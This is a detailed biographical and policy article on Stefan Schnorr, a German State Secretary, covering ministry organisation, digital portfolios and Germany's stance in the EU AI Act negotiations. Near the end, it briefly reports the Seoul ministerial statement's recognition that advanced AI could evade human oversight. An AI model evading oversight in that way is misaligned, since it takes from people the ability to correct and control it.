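# Stefan Schnorr: career, digital portfolio and public positions of a German State Secretary

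## From administrative judge to head of digital policy, 1992–2021

Stefan Schnorr (born 1962) is a German lawyer and civil servant. He headed digital and innovation policy at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs from 2015, and in December 2021 he became State Secretary, the highest civil servant in a ministry, at the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV). In both jobs he supervised the officials working on telecommunications and digital services, so much of Germany's policy on these subjects passed through his part of the ministry before reaching a minister.

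### How a federal ministry is layered

A minister, who is a politician, leads each German federal ministry. Parliamentary State Secretaries support the minister and are also politicians, normally members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. State Secretaries, despite the similar title, are civil servants who rank directly below the minister and run the administration. Each supervises several directorates-general (*Abteilungen*), the largest divisions of a ministry. These contain sub-directorates (*Unterabteilungen*), which in turn contain units (*Referate*) that each cover a narrow subject.

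The 9 November 2015 organisation chart (*Organisationsplan*) of the Ministry for Economic Affairs, then abbreviated BMWi, lists Sigmar Gabriel as minister, with three Parliamentary State Secretaries and three State Secretaries. The three State Secretaries divide ten directorates-general among themselves. Matthias Machnig has four: industrial policy, foreign trade, policy for small and medium-sized firms, and Schnorr's directorate-general for digital and innovation policy.

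An official's civil service rank does not always match their position in the chart. The head of a directorate-general is usually a *Ministerialdirektor*, and the head of a sub-directorate a *Ministerialdirigent*, one rank lower. Of the ten directorate-general heads in the November 2015 chart, five held the higher rank and two, including Schnorr, held the lower one. The chart gives no civil service rank for the other three.

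German civil servants normally hold office for life, but § 54 of the Federal Civil Service Act (*Bundesbeamtengesetz*, BBG) allows the Federal President to place "political civil servants" in temporary retirement at any time. In the ministries, this group consists of State Secretaries (pay grade B 11) and Ministerialdirektoren (B 9 or B 10). According to the research service of the Bundestag, membership depends only on formal rank, not on whether an official's tasks are political.

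The exception exists because a government needs people at the top of its ministries who share its direction. The FDP-Bundestagsfraktion (2021), the parliamentary group of the liberal Free Democrats, pointed to the parallel statute for officials of the German states, which requires political civil servants to remain in lasting agreement with the government's basic political views and aims. A government can therefore retire a State Secretary in whom it has lost confidence without proving misconduct or explaining its decision in public. When members of parliament asked for the reasons behind a series of such retirements, the government replied that it had given the Federal President reasons sufficient under the statute (§ 36 BBG at the time), but did not name them. Its answer, a Bundestag paper from the 2005–2009 legislative term, lists the cases by ministry, covering 13 State Secretaries and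 14 Ministerialdirektoren.

As a Ministerialdirigent, Schnorr stood outside this group in 2015, although he already led a directorate-general. As State Secretary he belonged to it.

### Judge, press officer and state representative, 1992–2010

The fullest official account of Schnorr's career is *Stefan Schnorr*, a biography in list form from the Federal Ministry of Transport, the successor to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV). It lists the same posts as the BMDV's earlier version, also titled *Stefan Schnorr*. Schnorr finished school in Lüdenscheid in 1982 and did his military service in Essen and Husum. The biography lists a law degree at the University of Trier under 1984 and a legal clerkship at the Higher Regional Court of Koblenz under 1989. Both years must mark the start of each stage, since two years is too short for military service and a German law degree.

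In 1992, Schnorr became a judge at the Trier Administrative Court, which hears disputes between public authorities and the citizens or companies affected by their decisions. He had passed the two state examinations required of lawyers and judges in Germany. The first follows university study, and the second follows a practical clerkship in courts, public authorities and law firms.

He served as a judge for about two years. In 1994 he went on secondment to the justice ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate, in Mainz, where he ran the press and public relations office until 2001. Table.Media's profile *Stefan Schnorr* (2022) dates his interest in digital matters to this job, because one of his first tasks was to set up the press office's first internet connections. The anecdote is thin evidence, and his first post with digital policy in its title came in 2015, 21 years after he moved to Mainz.

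In 2001 he moved to Berlin, to Rhineland-Palatinate's representation to the federal government and the European Union. Each German state keeps such an office in the capital, mainly because the state governments take part in federal legislation through the Bundesrat, the second chamber. Schnorr headed the legal department and became deputy director for federal affairs in 2006, though the ministry's list leaves it unclear whether he kept the first post. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* has him holding the two posts in succession, with responsibility for coordination with the Bundesrat in the second. A shorter biography, the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Stefan Schnorr*, omits the legal department and has him joining as deputy director in 2001, probably because it is condensed.

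In 2009 he moved to another state, Lower Saxony, and headed its representation to the federal government until March 2010. By then he had spent about nine years working on how federal bills affected the interests of the states. He brought experience of legislation and the press to the federal government, but nothing in the official accounts of these years concerns telecommunications or the internet.

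### Six posts at the Ministry for Economic Affairs

Schnorr joined the Ministry for Economic Affairs in March 2010 and held six posts there, five of them in the first five years. In the English versions of his biography, a "Director" heads a sub-directorate and a "Director-General" heads a directorate-general.

| From | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Information society and media | Sub-directorate |
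| Later in 2010 | Budget, staff, organisation and information technology | Sub-directorate |
| 2011 | Political staff and policy planning | Directorate-general |
| 2013 | IT, communication and postal policy | Directorate-general |
| 2014 | Crafts, commercial law and business promotion, education policy, liberal professions | Sub-directorate |
| April 2015 | Digital and innovation policy | Directorate-general |

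The second post was in internal administration and included the role of chief information officer. From January to the end of May 2011, Schnorr was also the ministry's IT Commissioner. His technology work at that time concerned the ministry's own computers.

His next post, in policy planning, brought him close to the minister. The BMWi's *Organisationsplan* for 1 April 2014, after his departure, gives an idea of what such a directorate-general covers: the minister's office, political planning, press work, speeches, and relations with parliament and cabinet. In 2013 he moved to the directorate-general for IT, communication and postal policy, his first top-level post in the field he would later lead for more than six years.

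The April 2014 chart shows him a level lower, as head of sub-directorate VII B in the directorate-general for small and medium-sized firms. The sub-directorate had five units for matters such as chambers of commerce, the liberal professions, vocational training and the examinations for master craftsmen. Ministerialdirektor Dauke headed the directorate-general responsible for telecommunications and postal policy. Neither the chart nor the biographies give a reason for the change.

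Schnorr moved to a lower post, but his pay may not have fallen. His rank in April 2014 was Ministerialdirigent, the same as when he again led a directorate-general in 2015. German civil servants ordinarily keep their rank when they change posts, so he was probably a Ministerialdirigent in 2013 as well. If so, the government could not have sent him into temporary retirement under the rule for Ministerialdirektoren, but this is an inference from the charts.

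### Digital and innovation policy, 2015–2021

In April 2015 Schnorr took over directorate-general VI, which Dauke had led a year before. It was now called "digital and innovation policy", although the ministry's November 2015 chart still used the older title, "innovation, IT and communications policy", in the entry for State Secretary Machnig. The new title appears in the BMWi's *Organisationsplan* for 1 July 2016.

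Some of the change was in the names of units. In April 2014 the directorate-general had a unit for basic questions of the "information society" and the IT industry, another for IT applications and a third for "convergent" information technology. By November 2015 the same three officials headed units for the Digital Agenda, for *Mittelstand Digital* (support for smaller firms seeking to digitise) and for the development of digital technologies. The Digital Agenda was the federal government's 2014 work programme. Rieger (2014), in *Wie verankert man Digitalpolitik in der Bundesregierung?*, a policy brief on how to anchor digital policy in the government, credited the programme with making broadband expansion, networked industry and secure digital communication priorities of German government policy for the first time. The new unit names may well predate Schnorr's arrival, and there is no basis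 for crediting him with them.

Other changes went deeper. The ministry gave the directorate-general a fourth sub-directorate, for standards and security, and by November 2015 it had 18 units:

- Sub-directorate VI A dealt with the regulatory framework. It had telecommunications and postal law, the law of digital services, international digital policy and internet governance, and the creative industries. It also supervised the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, post and energy networks.
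- VI B had the Digital Agenda at national and European level, the yearly National IT Summit, Mittelstand Digital, and a unit for the economics of digitisation and "digital sovereignty", roughly the capacity of a country to run its digital systems without depending on others.
- VI C funded research and innovation in smaller firms and supervised two federal institutes, one for measurement and one for the testing of materials.
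- VI D covered technical standards, patents, IT security in business, and the safety of products and industrial plants.

About a third of this portfolio had no particular connection with the internet. Schnorr was responsible for calibration and plant safety as well as telecommunications law, so the title "head of digital policy" is a little too narrow. It is also too wide, because he did not lead German digital policy as a whole. The unit for *Industrie 4.0*, the German term for networked manufacturing, belonged to the directorate-general for industrial policy, and responsibility was also split between ministries. *Auf den Spuren eines Politikfeldes* (Hösl and Kniep, 2020) uses organisation charts, interviews with officials and the ministries' own publications to trace how internet policy became a field of government work in Germany. It follows the growth of internet policy departments in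 the economics ministry, where Schnorr led one, and in the interior ministry, and interprets their creation partly as a way for each ministry to establish a position in the new field.

The chart in *Die Abteilung „Digital- und Innovationspolitik“ im BMWi 2016*, taken from the ministry's plan of 27 October 2016, shows the same four sub-directorates and 18 units as a year earlier, and still lists Schnorr as a Ministerialdirigent.

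Four larger projects in the following years involved subjects covered by his directorate-general: the federal government's artificial intelligence strategy of 2018, the European data infrastructure project Gaia-X, the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Berlin in 2019, and the telecommunications law of 2021. The evidence for a connection is strongest for the law and the forum, because Schnorr oversaw units for telecommunications law and internet governance in both 2015 and 2016. Unless the ministry later moved those units, their work on both projects would have gone through him.

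The charts are weaker evidence of Schnorr's role in the AI strategy and Gaia-X. No unit in the 2016 plan has artificial intelligence or cloud computing in its title; the closest are the units for digital technologies and for digital sovereignty. The plan is also two years older than the strategy, and the ministry may have reorganised in between. Even a unit with a matching name would show only that Schnorr was the responsible superior, not whether he shaped a text, negotiated it with other ministries or simply signed what his staff submitted.

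The official biographies list his posts but not his results. They mention none of the four projects, and no law, budget or negotiation from his years as Director-General. They don't name the ministers he served under or indicate whether he belongs to a party. They also don't explain his moves, and an explanation would be most useful for 2014. The European Internet Forum's profile omits that episode and places him "in several other divisions" of the ministry between his arrival in March 2010 and April 2015. A reader with only this profile would think he had advanced steadily.

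Schnorr left the Ministry for Economic Affairs in December 2021 and became State Secretary at the BMDV. Table.Media's *Digital policy* (2021) reported that month that parts of his old department were to move there too, though the ministries were still negotiating which ones.

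## The State Secretary's digital portfolio and its end, 2021–2025

Schnorr joined the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) in December 2021. The new coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) had renamed the ministry and given it to Volker Wissing, one of four FDP ministers. It had a wider digital brief than its predecessor, the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure, which two politicians of the Bavarian CSU, Alexander Dobrindt and then Andreas Scheuer, had led from 2013.

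Some of the added staff came from the Economics Ministry, where Schnorr had worked. Irina Soeffky, who headed the BMDV's sub-directorate for national, European and international digital policy, said she had come from there in a 2023 interview with BMZ Digital.Global, a website on the development ministry's digital work. Her move is consistent with Table.Media's report that parts of Schnorr's department were to follow him, though it does not show how many units moved. The Chancellery, meanwhile, lost the post of Minister of State for Digitalisation, which Dorothee Bär had held until 2021. None of the four ministers of state who came next had that title.

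The number of State Secretaries also rose from two under Scheuer to three under Wissing, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesministerien* (2024), a list of ministers and State Secretaries since 1990. Michael Güntner stayed on from Scheuer's time, and Hartmut Höppner and Schnorr joined him. Susanne Henckel replaced Güntner on 19 April 2022. The list gives a starting date for officials who arrived mid-term, as Henckel did, but none for Schnorr. This supports the December 2021 date in his official biographies over the 2022 date in some other accounts.

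### Five directorates-general, two of them digital

According to his Internet Governance Forum biography, Schnorr was responsible for five directorates-general:

- Central Services
- Budget and Shareholdings
- Digital and Data Policy
- Digital Connectivity
- Aviation

A parliamentary question of late 2024 lists the letter codes of the ministry's eleven directorates-general. Schnorr supervised five of them, corresponding to the codes Z, H, DP, DK and LF, including both with "digital" in their names. Roads and waterways were outside his area.

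Schnorr's title as the ministry's digital State Secretary, like "head of digital policy" before it, describes only part of the job. Central Services and Budget and Shareholdings concern the running of the ministry and the state's stakes in companies. He had already worked in internal administration at the Economics Ministry. Aviation has no obvious link to his earlier career, but it became the subject he spoke about in public after his digital portfolio ended.

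Some digital matters within the BMDV were also outside Schnorr's responsibility. Sub-directorate E 1, "Innovation, Digitalization, Connectivity", belonged to a directorate-general that was not among his five. *Dr. Claudia Elif Stutz*, the Federal Ministry of Transport's biography of a later State Secretary, shows that Stutz headed E 1 from 2021 to 2023.

### What other ministries kept

On 6 May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation (BMDS) by organisational decree, which allows a chancellor to redraw ministries without passing a law. GovInsider's *Germany sets up new digital ministry to spearhead WOG digitalisation* lists six bodies that had to give up digital tasks: the Chancellery and the ministries of the interior, transport, economics, finance and justice. Digital policy was therefore spread over at least these six bodies at the end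 of Wissing's term.

The Interior Ministry had the largest identifiable share of the rest. It was due to dissolve two departments, which had handled digital administration, digital society and IT procurement. The Justice Ministry was to hand over tasks on artificial intelligence. GovInsider does not specify what the Chancellery and the ministries of economics and finance gave up.

Schnorr's side of the BMDV was responsible for household broadband, while the Interior Ministry was largely responsible for the online forms people used to apply to public authorities. A 2024 European Commission report identified connectivity infrastructure and the digitisation of public services as the main weaknesses of Germany's digital development, and only the first was in Schnorr's field. The connectivity finding is unflattering for a ministry with a directorate-general for digital connectivity, but GovInsider's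 account of the report contains no figures, and the condition of a country's networks in 2024 reflects decisions made well before 2021.

Other ministries handled international digital policy. The Foreign Office had an ambassador for cyber foreign policy and cybersecurity, Regine Grienberger, and the development ministry ran digital projects in partner countries. Neither is among the six ministries in the 2025 decree.

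### Supervising the platforms

Soeffky's interview connects two government projects from 2024 with Schnorr's area: the German law implementing the EU's Digital Services Act and the strategy for international digital policy. She worked on digital policy at national, European and international level, so responsibility for both projects almost certainly ran from her through the directorate-general for Digital and Data Policy to Schnorr as the responsible superior. The interview does not credit him with any particular decision or negotiation.

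The Digital Services Act is an EU regulation that sets out the duties of online platforms, for instance in dealing with illegal content. It applies directly in every member state, so a national law mainly determines who enforces it. Soeffky said in 2023 that her ministry was working on the German law, which was meant to make the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, a strong supervisor of platforms and a central point of contact for people who believed that a platform had violated their rights.

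Soeffky wanted the state to respond to disinformation, hatred and cyberattacks without restricting free communication. Grienberger added that authoritarian governments also use security to justify more control over the internet. Having a regulator supervise platforms is meant to address both concerns, because the authority checks whether companies meet their duties and does not run or filter the network itself. Whether this works depends on how the authority uses its powers, and the passing of a law in 2024 does not show that it will. Platform regulation remained a government task after the BMDV was broken up, and the BMDS has a division for it.

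### The strategy for international digital policy

The second project had a broader aim and was harder to measure. Soeffky called the strategy a "compass for the entire German government" that would let ministries act more coherently on digital questions abroad. Her first priority was a free, global, decentralised and technically interoperable internet. The method was the "multi-stakeholder approach", in which governments settle the rules of the internet together with companies, researchers and civil society. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, works this way, and Soeffky put the number of participating countries at 174.

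The BMDV supported Partner to Connect, an International Telecommunication Union initiative to improve internet access around the world, and was working on digital skills in the G20 talks under India's presidency. The Foreign Office organised consultations in Africa, Asia and Latin America for the UN's technology envoy, who was preparing the Global Digital Compact, a set of general guidelines for digital cooperation between states.

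Grienberger said several ministries needed a common text because the digital ministry was more comfortable making laws at home than negotiating internationally, while the reverse was true of the Foreign Office and the development ministry. She thought the strategy would push all of them out of their "comfort zones". She also expected compromises, since the consultation would bring in contradictory comments and the cabinet would have the last word.

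The two officials offered no numerical targets. For Grienberger, success in ten years would mean an Internet Governance Forum that still existed and had wider acceptance, fewer people without internet access, and firmer international rules, especially against cybercrime. Soeffky agreed about the forum and hoped Germany would be an active and important player. Nobody could have judged the strategy by these standards in 2025. The only deadline in the interview was cabinet adoption at the end of 2023, but the strategy came in 2024. The delay mattered mainly because it left the BMDV only about a year to act on the strategy before the ministry was broken up.

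### November 2024: the coalition collapses and Schnorr stays

The coalition broke apart on 6 November 2024. Wissing left the FDP and remained minister, while the ministry's three Parliamentary State Secretaries, all from the FDP, resigned. Sören Bartol of the SPD, already a Parliamentary State Secretary at the housing ministry, took on the same role at the BMDV and received his certificate of appointment on 27 November.

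The civil servants at the top of the ministry kept their posts. The government could have sent Schnorr into temporary retirement because he was a political civil servant, but it did not. The BMDV's *Minister und Hausleitung*, a page of official portraits, shows him with Wissing, Bartol, Höppner and Henckel. Bartol joined only after the collapse, so all three State Secretaries must still have been in office then.

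The opposition CDU/CSU suspected that the SPD would use Bartol's arrival to bring its own people into the ministry. *Einsetzen eines neuen Parlamentarischen Staatssekretärs im Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) contains the CDU/CSU's questions and the government's reply. The CDU/CSU asked how many people the BMDV had hired since 21 November, and how many had come from the SPD's parliamentary group, its party offices or other ministries. The government reported a single case, in which a BMDV official on leave to work for the SPD group had returned early. It added that the ministry was being particularly restrained in staffing so as not to limit a future government's choices. The reply does not mention Schnorr, although he was responsible for the central directorate-general, which normally handles a ministry's personnel.

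### 6 May 2025: the digital tasks leave

Six months later Wissing handed over to two successors. Patrick Schnieder became transport minister and Karsten Wildberger minister for digital affairs and state modernisation (Federal Ministry of Transport, 2025). Wildberger came from business and belonged to none of the governing parties. The BMDV became the Federal Ministry of Transport (BMV).

Most of what Schnorr supervised in digital policy now has a recognisable counterpart in the BMDS. The ministry's *Organisational Chart* (2026), dated 1 May 2026, shows a directorate-general for digital infrastructure, headed by Husch, with eight divisions covering areas including telecommunications law, support for broadband construction, mobile networks, radio spectrum and network security. Breit heads a second directorate-general, for digital policy and the economy, with divisions for national, European,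 multilateral and bilateral digital policy, data law and artificial intelligence. Judging by their names, these are the closest successors to Digital Connectivity and to Digital and Data Policy. The match cannot be exact because the BMDS also took in staff and tasks from five other places.

The State Secretaries who took over the digital tasks came from outside the BMDV. The BMDS's *Organigramm* (2025), dated August, lists two, Markus Richter and Luise Hölscher. Richter had been a State Secretary at the Interior Ministry since 2020, and Hölscher had held that rank at the Finance Ministry. By May 2026 Richter was the only one left and was responsible for five of the ministry's six directorates-general, including those of Husch and Breit. The chart does not assign him the sixth, for communication and strategy. He is therefore Schnorr's successor in digital policy, with a wider remit that also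 covers federal IT and the modernisation of the administration. Soeffky moved to the BMDS as well, and by 2026 headed its directorate-general for internal services.

The Ministry of Transport kept responsibility for digital matters within transport. When the federal and state transport ministers met in Straubing on 29 and 30 October 2025, the agenda included self-driving vehicles, digital train control and electronic freight documents. The states asked the BMV to develop a national system of security certificates for the messages that vehicles and roadside equipment exchange. They also called for federal ministries to coordinate more closely on self-driving vehicles, and gave the economics and research ministries as examples without mentioning the BMDS.

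### State Secretary without a digital portfolio

Schnorr remained a State Secretary at the transport ministry after May 2025, when the digital tasks went to the BMDS. The attendance list in the minutes of the Verkehrsministerkonferenz (2025) meeting in Straubing names him as the BMV's State Secretary, directly below Schnieder. His biography from the Federal Ministry of Transport lists him as State Secretary "since 2021", with no end date, and uses the ministry's present name for the whole period. That entry does not show that the post included much of Germany's digital policy for more than three years.

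Schnorr was an exception in the handover, because Schnieder, a Christian Democrat, kept him although a government with an FDP minister had appointed him. Neither the biography nor the minutes give a reason, but a plausible one is that he was responsible for aviation, a part of his portfolio that stayed in the ministry. Henckel was also at the Straubing meeting, but as a State Secretary for Schleswig-Holstein. Stutz, the former head of sub-directorate E 1, became a State Secretary at the BMV in May 2025.

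His public appearances in 2026 were about aviation. On 3 February he acknowledged at an industry conference that "comparatively high" fees were leading airlines to move aircraft out of Germany. CAPA, an aviation research and news service, reports in *Germany's MoT State Secretary* (2026) that he said the government wanted to reduce the costs it imposed and expected the industry to modernise in return.

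The same month, Schnorr took part in a meeting with the air freight industry, described in *Branchendialog Luftfracht und Luftsicherheit* (2026), a press release from the German airports' association, ADV. The proposals included faster background checks for staff, with the same procedure nationwide, and no national additions to EU security rules. Ralph Beisel, ADV's chief executive, said that security and competitiveness must not contradict each other. Schnorr said that they did not, nearly repeating the industry's position.

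He went further on 23 April at a summit for airline managers, where he said operating costs in Germany were "definitely too high" and "toxic for the development of the aviation sector". He also announced plans for a "digital travel chain" to process passengers faster, so his job still included some digital policy. The system did not yet exist, but the government expected digitisation to save the economy more than €60 million a year and passengers more than a million hours, according to CAPA's *German Government to release aviation strategy in summer 2026* (2026).

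In July 2026 Merz replaced Schnieder with Steffen Bilger, according to Clean Energy Wire's *NGOs call for renewed clean transport focus as Merz replaces transport minister*. Bilger had been a Parliamentary State Secretary in the ministry under Scheuer. Schnorr's April appearance shows that he was still in office almost a year after the ministry lost its digital tasks, but it predates the change of minister and so does not show whether he stayed on under Bilger.

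## What Schnorr and his ministry said about AI and the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, was the largest decision on AI policy during Schnorr's years at the BMDV. His minister, Volker Wissing, publicly argued for lighter rules. Schnorr spoke about AI at several international meetings, but he is not known to have commented on the AI Act itself.

### The law and the ministries responsible for it

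The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 as a kind of product safety regulation. The stricter rules apply to the riskier uses of AI, and Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts, describes four groups:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans these systems, which include manipulative AI and certain ways of scoring people's social behaviour.
- **High risk:** systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or in products such as medical devices, must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight.
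- **Limited risk:** people must be able to tell, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds no particular duties.

Foundation models fit badly into this scheme. A foundation model is a large AI model that companies can adapt to many uses, so the same model may end up in a video game and in software that sorts job applications without its developer knowing about either. The member states adopted their common text on 6 December 2022, a few days after the release of ChatGPT, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiations between Parliament, member states and Commission, known as the trilogue, began immediately afterwards. The German federal government gave both adoption dates in a parliamentary paper answering questions from the Left party.

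In Germany, the Ministry for Economic Affairs, which Schnorr had left in 2021, and the Justice Ministry led the implementation of the Act. According to a biography on the AIDAQ website, Evelyn Grass, a head of division at the economics ministry, led this work together with the Justice Ministry. The Justice Ministry also announced the member states' approval of the law in February 2024. The two ministries therefore probably led the negotiations too, although a government can assign negotiation and implementation to different ministries.

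The BMDV still had a say, because German ministries are supposed to agree on a common position before the government votes in Brussels. A ministry without the lead can therefore hold up a decision. Wissing also argued his case in public when the talks reached foundation models.

### November and December 2023: the dispute over foundation models

The European Parliament wanted to impose duties on every developer of a foundation model, however the model was later used. For example, developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting a model on the market. By November 2023, the negotiators were also discussing a tiered system, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable.

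Germany, France and Italy objected in a joint paper that month, arguing that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the underlying technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which the German debate also called regulated self-regulation. Developers would have to publish model cards describing what a model can do and its limits. The three governments wanted no sanctions at first, but left open adding them later if developers broke the codes.

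Wissing also wanted standards bodies to regulate AI models, according to the headline of Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023), published on 26 November. These bodies write technical standards, largely with experts sent by companies, so much of the detail would come from engineers rather than legislators. The same article described a dispute that could derail the whole law. Some participants were already considering concluding the negotiations under the Belgian presidency of the Council, in the first half of 2024, in which case the trilogue planned for 6 December would not be the last.

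The Commission and the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the member states, proposed compromises at the end of November. The trilogue opened on 6 December and was still going the next day, when the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Sandra Wachter briefed journalists. Hacker, of the European University Viadrina, expected a deal on foundation models based on a Spanish draft of 28 November. He said such a deal would mean that the three governments' "fundamental opposition" to binding rules had failed. The negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December.

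### The arguments for and against self-regulation

German industry associations largely backed the three governments. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a statement from Bitkom, the country's main digital industry association, its president Ralf Wintergerst called tiered rules for foundation models the wrong approach. He argued that the tiers would depend on a model's size, which is not a measure of risk. He also thought that developers could neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others built on their models. Wintergerst preferred a thorough law to a quick one and pointed to the EU's data protection regulation, which in his view still caused legal uncertainty after five years. He feared that strict rules would drive AI companies and experts abroad.

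The German AI Association (2023), which represented more than 400 AI companies, agreed with much of this. It considered classification by computing power impractical and inflexible, and warned that European developers might face prohibitive costs or have to disclose trade secrets. It also wanted copyright left to existing law.

But many of its members used other companies' models, and self-regulation had a drawback for them. A small firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements. Without adequate documentation from the developer, it may be unable to do so, and it carries a liability risk it can't assess. The association therefore supported a clearly defined list of minimum duties for developers towards companies that build on their models. This departed significantly from the governments' paper, which was meant to help the same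 industry.

Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar point more sharply in the briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). She compared a foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and said it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter and leave the spring alone. She wanted developers, companies building applications and users all to have duties. She also drew the opposite conclusion from Wintergerst's argument about foreseeability. She said that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can predict its risks, it is high-risk by definition.

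Wachter's argument is stronger, at least for defects that a model passes on to every product built with it, because only the developer can correct those at the source. Wintergerst's is stronger for harms that depend on a particular use, such as a company applying a hiring tool carelessly. The Act already had high-risk rules for these cases, so regulating models did not rule out regulating uses.

Hacker's main objection was that companies can abandon self-regulation, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. This is a good argument against voluntary codes, but the joint paper called its codes mandatory and allowed for later sanctions. How well the codes worked would have depended on how soon sanctions followed, and the three governments set no date for them.

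He also disputed the claim about costs. Citing a study by the Future Society, a think tank, he put the cost of developing a top model at about €60 million and the cost of complying with rules like the Parliament's at about one percent of that. He thought companies such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France could afford this because the rules mostly required what good developers already did. One percent is a small burden, but the estimate was for very large models and may not hold for developers with much smaller budgets.

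Hacker partly agreed with the industry about size. He thought that models below the top tier could also pose significant risks, including writing malware and helping with bioterrorism. He concluded that these models should be subject to more duties, whereas Bitkom had concluded that the tiers should be abolished.

Wachter criticised the role of standards in the Act, though neither scholar discussed Wissing's idea about standards bodies in the opening part of the briefing. She said industry wrote most of the standards and the only two civil society organisations involved were observers without a vote. Since many developers would then certify their own compliance, she wanted citizens to have a right to complain. Her criticism would apply more strongly to a system in which standards replaced legal duties.

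### How much of the German position survived

The three governments lost on the main point, as the final AI Act places binding duties on providers of what it calls general-purpose AI models. All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, though providers of many open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

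The law also kept computing power as a criterion, which both associations had opposed. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Spanish presidency had originally suggested 10²⁶, while Hacker wanted 10²⁴ to make sure the law covered the best models of 2023.

The Act uses codes and standards to help companies comply with duties that the legislators set. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties until European standards are available for the same purpose. Germany, France and Italy had wanted a larger role for codes, in place of detailed statutory duties, and Wissing had wanted standards bodies to do the regulating. The Act's four risk groups match Germany's broader preference for regulating applications, but the Commission's proposal had taken that approach from the start.

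The December agreement still needed the member states' formal approval, and in January 2024 it was unclear whether Germany would give it. The AI association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) reacted on 26 January with "some astonishment". It had criticisms of the Act too, especially its definition of AI, but it asked whether sending a political signal was worth letting the Act fail. With European elections approaching, a delay could have left companies uncertain for months. The association, Germany's best-known AI lobby, was by then more willing to accept the law than part of the government seemed to be.

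On 2 February the Justice Ministry announced that the member states had approved the Act unanimously, according to a podcast from ZEVEDI (2024), a German centre for responsible digitalisation. Germany had voted for a law containing the binding duties it had opposed in November.

Wissing's preferences changed little afterwards. In *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, an article that followed the government's 2024 Digital Summit, he accepted the Act as the first comprehensive framework of its kind but asked for proportionate implementation. He argued that overregulation put European companies at a disadvantage and drove innovation abroad. He favoured "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

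He also promoted two voluntary instruments. One was the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. The other was a minimum standard that his ministry was developing for AI applications below the high-risk threshold. Companies could use it to show customers that their products were reliable, and the next step was to test it on applications already in use. Unlike the 2023 proposal for foundation models, this standard did not replace any of the Act's duties.

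### Schnorr's own statements

These were Wissing's positions, and Schnorr may not have shared them, since a State Secretary carries out the minister's policy whether or not he agrees with it. Schnorr's few known remarks on AI are short, and all come from international events between October 2023 and April 2025.

The fullest statement is from the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 8 October 2023, a few weeks before the dispute over foundation models. Schnorr spoke from the floor after a panel on the future of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that gave rise to the forum. According to the rough captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023), he named artificial intelligence, social media, hate speech and disinformation as new challenges. He called the multi-stakeholder approach the "only possibility to handle these challenges" and promised continued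 German support for it. He also backed the UN's planned Global Digital Compact and warned against creating structures parallel to the forum.

Schnorr's remark should not be read as opposition to the AI Act. He was speaking about internet governance to an audience that cared about the forum's survival, and he mentioned AI only as one item in a list. Taken literally, though, the remark is a strong claim about AI. Sigbjørn Gjelsvik, a Norwegian minister on the panel, had just described the forum as an informal body that makes no binding decisions, while Schnorr's own government was negotiating a binding law. Schnorr also did not mention the problem, which panellist Chat Garcia Ramilo of the Association for Progressive Communications had raised, that participants in such processes differ in power and have conflicts of interest.

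The forum held a separate session on AI the next day, with speakers from Google, Meta and several governments. Schnorr was not among the panellists the moderator introduced. Ulrik Knudsen, deputy secretary-general of the OECD, mentioned there that some people "even talk about existential threats", according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023).

In May 2024 Schnorr attended the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. An Associated Press photograph in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) shows him listening at the ministers' session on 22 May. He also discussed the summit's results and the future of the Hiroshima AI Process with the Japanese delegation, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Neither source quotes him.

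Germany was among the countries that adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, the ministers recognised that advanced AI could pose severe risks, for instance by evading human oversight or helping people develop chemical or biological weapons. Schnorr attended the summit, which connects him more closely with this statement than with any other text on severe AI risk. But the statement is a joint position of governments, and his part in drafting it is unknown.

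Nine days later, on 31 May, he took part in a panel at the ATxAI conference in Singapore on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or sound that AI has generated or altered. The organiser's summary, AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024* (2024), paraphrases him in one sentence as saying that deepfakes posed risks to democratic processes and eroded trust. This is his only known remark about a specific danger from AI. The panellists also agreed that technical measures, such as digital signatures that show where an image comes from, needed sound policy alongside them. The summary attributes this view to the panel as a whole, so it is weaker evidence of what Schnorr thought.

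He spoke three times at the next Internet Governance Forum, in Riyadh in December 2024, and did not mention AI. He discussed how to carry out the Global Digital Compact, which the UN had adopted that September. He said human rights had to remain at the core of the digital future, and listed privacy, freedom of expression, access to information, and resistance to censorship and internet shutdowns. He called the forum the "only instrument" for putting the compact into practice and wanted it to include more people from poorer countries.

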